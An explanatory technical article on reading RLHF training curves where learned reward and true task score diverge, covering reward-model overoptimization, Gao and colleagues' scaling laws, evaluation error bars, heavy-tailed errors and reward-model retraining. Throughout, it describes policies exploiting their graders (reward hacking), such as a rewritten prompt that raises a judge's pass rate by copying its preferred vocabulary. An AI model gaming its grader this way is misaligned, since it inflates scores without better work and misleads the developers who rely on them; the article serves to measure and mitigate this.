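# Interpreting learning curves where learned reward and true task score come apart

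## What the two curves measure

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after its first training on text. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Each training step changes that rule. The grader may be a reward model trained on examples of which of two answers people prefer, a language model acting as judge, or a program that runs tests on the policy's code.

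The learned reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the score that the grader gives and training pushes up. The true score is how well the policy does the intended task, which the grader only approximates. Developers save copies of the policy, or checkpoints, during training. From these they can plot two curves, one of the learned reward and one of the estimated true score on held-out problems, which the policy never saw in training. When the curves separate, the policy may have begun to exploit the grader (also called reward hacking), gaining reward through the grader's errors instead of through better work. But the grader's scores may also have been too high from the first step, or the held-out test may be too small to show anything.

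### How a grader learns, and how training raises its score

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe for a reward model. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer takes a language model and attaches a small output layer, so that it produces a single number r for any prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

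P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores give each option a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, usually in a single pass over the data. The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102, so the data don't determine where zero lies.

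Reinforcement learning then runs as a loop. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm from the AI company DeepSeek, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm makes the first answer (+0.4) more probable and the last (−0.3) less probable. The standard version also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. The updated policy then generates new answers. A measurement is on-policy if it uses answers from the current policy rather than a fixed data set. This matters because a reward model can do well on old comparisons but badly on the answers the policy has since learned to generate.

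Best-of-n sampling raises the learned reward without training the policy. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Increasing n raises the learned reward, but also the chance that the grader overrates one of the answers.

### How far the policy has moved

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method has moved the answers from those of the starting model. They sample answers from the current policy, take the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each answer, subtract the logarithm of the probability under the starting model, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often, and the trained policy gives the first one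 80% of the time. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Many developers also subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, which keeps the policy near the starting model.

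Charts of learned reward and true score often put KL divergence on the horizontal axis instead of training steps. KL measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not how much harm that movement does. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimize, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a toy example with three worthless answers that are equally likely at the start. The grader wrongly gives one of them a score of 1, so the starting model's average score is 0.33 when it should be 0. A policy that moves 0.28 nats away from the overrated answer averages 0.15, while one that moves only 0.013 nats towards it averages 0.40.

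### Where the reference score comes from, and what it costs

Nobody observes the true score directly. Wahi calls it an idealization and asks that a study state what its independent evaluation measures. Studies instead measure a reference score, which can come from human ratings, hidden tests, a stronger panel of judges, or a larger "gold" reward model whose scores are treated as true.

The choice between human and AI judges depends largely on cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Rating 500 answers at each of 20 checkpoints takes 10,000 judgments, which would cost roughly $10,000 or more with people and under $100 with an AI judge. By Lambert's rule of thumb, however, human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-made data have low noise and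 high bias. Averaging many AI judgments does not remove that bias.

Gao and colleagues avoided the expense with a simulation in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences and smaller reward models learned from its choices. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 9*, describe a variant from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the model used for optimization did not carry over to the other. This design detects errors specific to one reward model, but not errors that come from misled raters, because both models learned from the raters' preferences.

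A reference score can also fail to measure the relevant fault at all. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model validated nearly anything users told it. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overfitting is a gap in one quantity between two data sets. For example, the same grader might give a policy 90% of the available reward on its training prompts and 70% on new ones. In overoptimization, two quantities diverge on the same data. The learned reward keeps rising, even on prompts the policy has never seen, as Lambert stresses, while the true score falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which more proxy (learned) reward strictly lowers the true reward. Under this strict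 definition, a policy can exploit its grader for a long time without overoptimizing.

Memorized answers and shortcuts that work on the judge need different checks. Wahi notes that testing on new problems with the old judge will reveal memorized answers, but not a shortcut that works on that judge for every problem. Using a second judge on the old problems can reveal the shortcut without revealing the memorization.

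An ordinary training log mixes disagreement between graders with the effect of changing the questions. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions, with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) as the source of reward, and tested on a separate set, HealthBench-Hard. Over steps 400 to 600, the training reward averaged 98.0% and the reference score on HealthBench-Hard averaged 28.2%, a difference of about 70 points. But on the HealthBench-Hard answers, the learned reward exceeded the reference score by 40.3 points. The remaining 30 points or so came from the change of questions rather than from disagreement between graders. From here on, "gap" therefore means the learned reward minus the reference score on the same answers and the same scale.

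### Putting both scores on one scale

The true score and the proxy reward must be on a common scale before the gap between them can be interpreted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports raw values of both for its starting policies. In a traffic simulation, the true score is −1,004 and the proxy is 1,474. In the language-model experiment, the true score is 15.97 and the proxy is −0.29. Subtracting the true score from the proxy gives a gap of about 2,479 in the first case and −16 in the second, but neither gap reflects exploitation, because these policies have not yet been optimized against the proxy.

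Researchers usually correct for this by centring and rescaling the scores on each curve. They subtract the starting policy's average score, then divide by the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a reward model gives the starting policy an average of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and gives a later checkpoint 7.0. On the new scale, the policy has gained 2.0. If the reference score rose from −1.0 to −0.25, with a starting standard deviation of 0.5, it gained 1.5. The gap between the curves is then 0.5 standard deviations, whereas the gap between the raw scores is 7.25.

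Gao and colleagues rescaled scores slightly differently. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold model's scores to a variance of 1, and then rescaled each smaller model's scores until its predicted preferences best matched the gold model's on a validation set. A one-point lead then implies about the same odds of preference on either scale. The two procedures can yield different gaps for the same run, so a published gap is hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were rescaled.

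A gap can be harmless even when both scores are on the same scale. Wahi gives the simplest example, a grader equal to the true score plus a constant. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the grader adds 0.3 to each, giving 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The gap is 0.3 at every checkpoint, but the answers rank the same under either score, so best-of-n picks the same one. Group-relative training is also unaffected, because subtracting the group's average cancels the constant. Further optimization therefore doesn't make this gap harmful. Centring removes it, as does Wahi's suggestion of reporting the gap minus its starting value.

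Conversely, a grader with almost no gap at the start can ruin a policy. Wahi computes a case with five possible answers in which the starting model averages 0.31 on the true score and 0.30 from the grader. The answer the grader scores highest, at 1.00, has a true score of 0.10, and the starting model gives it once in 200 tries. Best-of-n first raises the true score to about 0.68, at n = 8. As n grows into the thousands, best-of-n converges on that top-graded answer and the true score falls to 0.10. The outcome depends on how the grader ranks the answers that optimization will eventually reach, and the average gap at the start gives almost no information about that ranking.

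### Patterns the two curves can form

Once the scores share a scale, a reader may meet any of these:

- Both rise together. In the medical run of *Rubric Dropout* this lasted until about step 240, and the policy was improving by either measure.
- Both rise and the gap widens. Random error in the grader is enough to cause this. Gao and colleagues work out the case of a grader equal to the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true score. The gap keeps growing and the true score never falls.
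- The learned reward rises and the true score flattens. Wahi reports an example from the automatic rewriting of prompts. A new prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at identifying defects stayed where it was. That is exploitation with no decline. A flat reference can also mean that the policy, or the test, has reached its limit.
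- The learned reward rises and the true score falls. After step 240 the medical run's reference score slid from its peak of 31.2%, the learned reward climbed to 72%, and the gap went from 29 to 44 points. On science questions the fall from the peak was 22 points.
- The true score rises while the learned reward stays flat. A grader near its ceiling can produce this, because a policy that already collects 98% of the marks has almost no room to show further progress there.

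A single run can pass through several of these. The best-known sequence is the rise, peak and fall that Gao and colleagues fitted, but Wahi cites work on best-of-n in which the true score can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. Researchers define the onset of exploitation as the training step at which it first becomes measurable under a stated rule. The onset may come well before the true score peaks, since real improvement can outweigh exploitation for a while.

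### How much a held-out score moves by chance

A test score would be somewhat different with another, equally good set of problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score as √(p(1 − p)/n) when each answer is either right or wrong, where p is the share correct and n is the number of problems. With 500 problems and 50% correct, that is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores of this kind has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.2 points. Its 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, so a fall from 50% to 45% on such a test could easily be luck.

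The medical run above fell by three points, which would be about one standard error on a right-or-wrong test of 500 problems. The evidence for a decline is stronger than one such test would provide, because the lower figure is an average over 200 training steps and scores on the science questions fell much more. But the peak is the highest of many noisy scores, which is usually a little too high and so exaggerates the decline.

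Scoring the same problems at both checkpoints makes the measured difference between them much more precise. A problem that is hard for one checkpoint tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting the scores problem by problem cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference drops from 3.2 points to 2.2, about the error of a single score. Wang (2025) compared a very large number of model pairs in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and gives the same result as a rule of thumb. Two checkpoints of one run resemble each other more than most pairs of models do, so the error of their difference may well be smaller.

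Even with pairing, chance affects the scores because the policy may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and calls the variation from the choice of problems data noise. Prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons, Wang finds. Sampling more answers per problem reduces it, as does averaging over neighbouring checkpoints. Wang uses the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. With one answer per problem, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

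A smooth reference curve is weaker evidence than it looks because every checkpoint is tested on the same problems. The fluctuation between checkpoints therefore reflects only prediction noise, and the whole curve may be too high or too low, or have a different slope than it would on other problems. Uncertainty is greater when problems come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

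Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. Under assumptions more cautious than Wang's rule of thumb, including only a moderate correlation between two models' scores across problems, a test of 500 problems with one answer each can reliably detect a drop of about 8 points. With ten answers per problem, it can detect a drop of just under 5 points. Detecting a 3-point drop four times out of five takes about 1,000 problems, even with no prediction noise.

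## A simulated test: the true score rises, peaks and falls

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from a 2022 simulation by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a gold reward model in place of human raters. The learned reward keeps rising, while the true score rises, peaks and then falls.

### The set-up

The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained graders on the rest. The graders ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so each was smaller than the model it was trained to imitate. The researchers then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and in some runs one with 6 billion, against these graders, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

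One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter grader, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a learned reward of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

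### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measure distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. They describe R, the gain in gold score at distance d, with one formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a controls the initial rise in the true score, and b controls how strongly the score is pulled back down. Their values differ between methods and can depend on the grader. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at ln d = a/b − 1. At that point the bracket (a − b·ln d) equals b, so the peak's height is b·d. The table works through both methods with invented values.

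| | Best-of-n, a = 1, b = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, a = 1, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) = 2.5 | exp(a/b − 1) ≈ 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | about 20 nats |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) = 1.25 | b·d ≈ 1.8 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 25 nats | about 148 nats |

For best-of-n, 6.25 nats corresponds to n of about 1,400. Losing the whole gain, at 25 nats, would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With these values, best-of-n does only mild damage at any practical n: at n = 60,000 the score is still 1.16. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because every step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In the experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The distance d therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so one can read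 the second formula as a curve over training time.

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Whatever the values of a and b, a reinforcement-learning policy at half the peak's KL divergence has 95% of the maximum gain, and one at twice the peak's divergence has 92%. A held-out test with an error of several points won't show which side of the peak a checkpoint is on. The peak's location is also very sensitive to b. If b drops from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves from 20 to 106 nats and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1. An estimate of b from early in a run will therefore give only a rough idea of where the peak is.

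### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they later sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the gold scores still followed it. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. Fits to the low-KL part of each curve extrapolated well to the rest, but the researchers had already seen such curves when they chose the formula. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong near the start of training, though a version with a finite slope there extrapolated much worse.

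They found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward. It grew roughly linearly with d, but a straight line fitted it poorly, and fits to the early part of a run underestimated later values. Even in this controlled setting, only one of the two scores that make up the gap, the gold score, was predictable. The near-straight climb of the learned reward also doesn't show where the gold score peaks, and in an ordinary run the learned reward is the only curve a developer has without extra measurement.

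### What moves the peak

The true score peaked higher with larger graders. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly in line with the logarithm of the grader's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for graders of every size, and only b had to change.

More comparisons also helped, once there were at least about 2,000. With fewer, graders of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it considerably. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data.

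*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one, along with a reason for the square root in d. Suppose the true scores of the possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the starting model can then gain at most σ√(2K), however good its grader. Two nats allow a gain of up to 2σ, and doubling that takes eight nats. The comparisons set a second limit, σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The lower limit applies, so once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more KL divergence cannot raise the maximum gain, because the grader's data contain no more information about which answers are good.

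The experiments in that paper used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold score grew in line with √(ln M), as predicted, though for the smallest graders a plain logarithm fitted about as well. This growth is slow, since the 500-fold increase in data across that range raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The tests covered best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of stored answers, so the law remains untested on policies that change through training.

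Gao and colleagues found that the 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned reward and gold score. The larger policy was no quicker to exploit the grader. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can manipulate a grader deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

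### A KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, the amount subtracted from the reward for moving away from the starting model. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run with a strong penalty levelled off at a shorter distance, with the same gold score as a run without a penalty at that distance. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending the run sooner.

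At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty earned more learned reward than runs without one but showed no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Two policies can therefore be equally good and equally far from the starting model yet show different gaps, merely because only one was trained with a penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

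### A gap that widens while quality improves

Some of the gap in these experiments is harmless, of the kind that independent random error in the grader produces. If the true score X and the error Z are both normally distributed, the expected true score of an answer with learned reward c = X + Z is:

E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the gain in true score per point of learned reward. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error stays within a narrow range rather than being normally distributed. Suppose X and Z both average zero. If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true score, the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and an answer with a learned reward of 5 has an expected true score of 4. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true score, the fraction is 0.2, and the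 same answer has an expected true score of 1, which is 4 points below its learned reward. More optimization still improves the answers in this second case, but each further point of learned reward adds only 0.2 to the expected true score and widens the gap by 0.8.

Multiplying the learned reward by the fraction eliminates this gap without changing which answer ranks highest. The gap arises because the grader's scores are too spread out for the information behind them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* makes this point more generally. In its model, learned and true reward agree on average, no matter how hard one optimizes, if the grader's score is the best estimate of the true score that its comparisons allow. With such a grader, a shortage of data makes the curve level off but doesn't make it fall.

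Under the formula, the true score can never fall as the learned reward rises. The gold score did fall in the experiments, so independent noise of this kind cannot fully explain the result. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the grader's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the grader would learn to reward length. Optimization would then produce answers far longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues interpret *a* as reflecting the harmless noise and *b* as reflecting this second kind of error, but a good fit to the curve doesn't confirm that interpretation.

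### What heavy-tailed errors change

The noise model also fails if very large errors are too common. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how heavy-tailed errors affect a policy that a KL penalty is supposed to restrain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

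In an invented example, a policy gives 1% of its answers a form that the grader overrates by at least 1,000 points and leaves the other 99% alone, which raises its average learned reward by at least 10. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model depends on how rare such answers were at the start. If errors above x have probability 1/x³, a heavy tail, the starting model produced these answers once in a billion tries, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. The policy can gain the same 10 points with only 0.02 nats if 0.1% of its answers have errors of 10,000 points. If errors above x have probability e^(−x), either change takes about 10 nats. With heavy tails, the learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy hardly moves and the true score stays about where it began. A KL penalty does not prevent this, and a chart with KL divergence on the horizontal axis would show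 almost nothing happening.

Heavy-tailed error can also make the true score rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that returns only answers whose learned reward exceeds some threshold. If the error in that reward is independent of the true score and has a much heavier tail, the average true score returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, because nearly all the highest learned rewards come from a huge error rather than from quality. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the true score rises indefinitely.

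The available evidence points to light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings of tokens. A search for inputs that the larger model scores too highly found one with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That input was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. However, the tests measured the reward, not its error, and a stronger search might find worse inputs.

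Light-tailed errors can explain the observed fall only if they depend on the quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, in which the things that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. They also mention the alternative that OpenAI's graders had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open graders.

The depth of a fall helps to separate the two explanations. Some methods, such as best-of-n, choose among the starting model's answers only by favouring higher learned reward. Among answers with the same error, whatever its size, a higher learned reward means a higher true score, so such a method favours the better ones. If the error is independent of quality, the average true score therefore can't end up below where it started. A fall below the starting score is a sign that errors and quality are linked.

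El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and gives a case of the strong form, in which the true score falls from a positive starting average towards zero. The score fell faster with a lighter tail, so thin tails are reassuring only when that assumption holds.

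### How general the hump is

Exploitation can occur without a separate grader. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far the policy could move. GPT-4 supplied the reference score by comparing the policy's summaries with those in the data set.

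All three methods produced a hump. When the policy had the most freedom to move, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest one trained with IPO hardly declined. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the hump is better established than its exact formula.

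The cause may be different here. Suppose one rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2, another prefers answer 2 to answer 1, and nobody has rated answer 3. If the starting model gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability, DPO's training loss is at its minimum whenever the policy also gives them equal probability, even if it gives nearly all its probability to answer 3. Rafailov and colleagues use this example to show how training can drift towards answers that nobody has compared. The usual training statistics don't reveal the drift. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy on the preference data had little or no relation to the win rate.

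The pattern also occurs when the grader is a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using a judge of the same size that chose between two stories at a time. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. The policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later self. An untrained version of the judge agreed with the gold judge on only 60% of test pairs, against 83% for the trained one. The untrained judge's policy peaked lower but was rated higher at step 460, at 542. Subtracting the gold judge's ratings from the training judge's would not measure the gap between learned reward and true score, because each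 judge's Elo ratings have their own scale.

With best-of-n, the hump is one possibility among several. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, rank the starting model's answers by learned reward and ask how the true score changes along the ranking. As n grows, the selected answer comes from ever closer to the top: on average from the 90th percentile at n = 9 and the 99th at n = 99. This gives four shapes:

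- If higher-ranked answers are better throughout, the true score keeps improving.
- If they are better over most of the ranking but worse near the top, it rises and then falls.
- If they are worse at first but better near the top, it falls and then recovers.
- If they are worse throughout, any selection does harm.

A small fault in how the learned reward scores its top-ranked answers is enough to make the true score rise, peak and fall. In one of their tests, the learned reward was correct except among the 5% of answers it ranked highest, where better answers got lower rewards. Because best-of-n returns the highest-ranked of n answers, a learned reward with this fault can still be wrong about nearly all the answers users see. The chance that the returned answer comes from the faulty 5% is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% at n = 10 and 92% at n = 50.

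The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it turns at most once for any bounded true score. Suppose a made-up grader ranks answers whose true scores are either 0 or 1. The bottom half of the ranking scores 0, the next 49% scores 1, the next 0.99% scores 0 and the top 0.01% scores 1. The expected true score rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 6, drops to 0.06 at n = 500 and climbs to 0.99 at n = 50,000. The claim does hold when the true score turns no more than once along the ranking. Without that condition, a decline doesn't prove that more selection would lower the true score further, though few developers could draw enough samples to find out.

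### The gold model is not a person

Gao and colleagues raise an objection to their own experiments, which is that the "true" score came from another model. The gold model and the graders were all versions of GPT-3, and reward models tend to have correlated errors, so the graders may have imitated the gold model better than they would have imitated people. The simulation also leaves out the difference between what raters mark as better and what people want. Both points suggest that graders trained on human ratings would do worse than the simulated ones.

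A gold model can also be wrong about unusual answers, and optimization produces many of those. In the riddle above, it scored the wrong answer, the pothole, higher than the right one, the sponge. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but they say this does not show that it can judge the stories a policy writes late in training. Part of a measured fall could be the gold judge's error, and a fall that readers would notice could be missing from its scores.

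*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated raters with human ones. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (66%). But it could still give qualitatively different results, especially on overoptimization, because its judgments varied less than human ones. The researchers replaced it with a pool of 13 simulated raters and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. The simulation then reproduced the overoptimization they saw with human feedback and ranked training methods in almost the same order as human raters.

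By that standard, the labels in the 2022 experiments are a doubtful imitation of human ones, because they came from one model and had no noise. But the fall doesn't depend on clean labels or simulated raters. Khalaf and colleagues also observed it with 25% label noise, and a 2020 OpenAI study of summarization, described in the next section, found it with human raters. The values of a and b, however, are specific to one gold model, one family of graders and one set of prompts, so a developer can't use them to work out where the peak lies in another run.

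## Reward models that become less accurate as the policy changes

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in their gold scores to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If they are right, a reward model can become less accurate during a run even though it never changes.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Raters compared each policy's summaries with ones that people had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, raters preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences.

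That result compares whole policies, and it comes from an early version of the reward model. The main reward models kept some of their accuracy on a trained policy's summaries. When comparing pairs of these summaries, they agreed with raters 62% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on a sample of comparisons. ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on the starting models' summaries and about 50% of the time on the trained policy's.

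### Why the best fit moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the loss of accuracy to a change in which answers are common. A reward model is trained to minimize its average error on pairs of answers that the starting model wrote. No reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, so some error remains, and it can be large on rare answers because they barely affect the average. Reinforcement learning then makes some of those rare answers common. The reward model's parameters stay the same, so they no longer give the lowest average error.

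After the policy changes, a grader can favor longer answers even where extra length lowers quality. Suppose, as an invented example, that the quality of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words, and the grader can only fit a straight line. If the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words, the best line (by least squares) rises by 2 points per 100 words. If a later policy's answers are spread evenly between 200 and 400 words, the best line falls by 2 points per 100 words. More comparisons from the starting model would only confirm the upward slope. Ackermann and colleagues prove more generally that the excess error can persist even with unlimited data from the starting model.

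### Reweighting the old comparisons

Collecting new human labels on the current policy's answers would fix this, but it costs money. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels through importance weighting. They weight each old pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the starting model was. If the current policy is twice as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is six. With enough data, the reward model fitted this way approaches the best fit for the current policy.

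Refitting after every update would cost too much, so the researchers train the policy on 100,000 samples, refit the reward model, and repeat. They also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate there. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged how often each policy's answers beat the reference answers in the data set:

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With correction, three stages |
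|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs (three). The win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model, supplied both the labels and the final judgments.

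It is much less clear that the reweighting produced these gains. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL reference point while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The reweighting was also very mild. Importance weights vary so much that they make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. Long answers can produce far larger ratios, but most pairs probably counted almost equally.

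The mechanism is easier to see in their two-dimensional toy problem, which uses the full weights. The reward model's accuracy on the current policy's answers fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. A refit after 200,000 samples made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum. But even full weights can only change how much each old answer counts, so reweighting doesn't help if none of those answers resembles what the policy now writes.

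### Retraining on fresh answers

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the more expensive remedy, retraining the reward model on new comparisons, in simulation. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learned from these labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The best variant pooled the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the original model each round.

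The gap between learned reward and gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The larger pool of data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a variant that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, though it scored lower than the pooled version.

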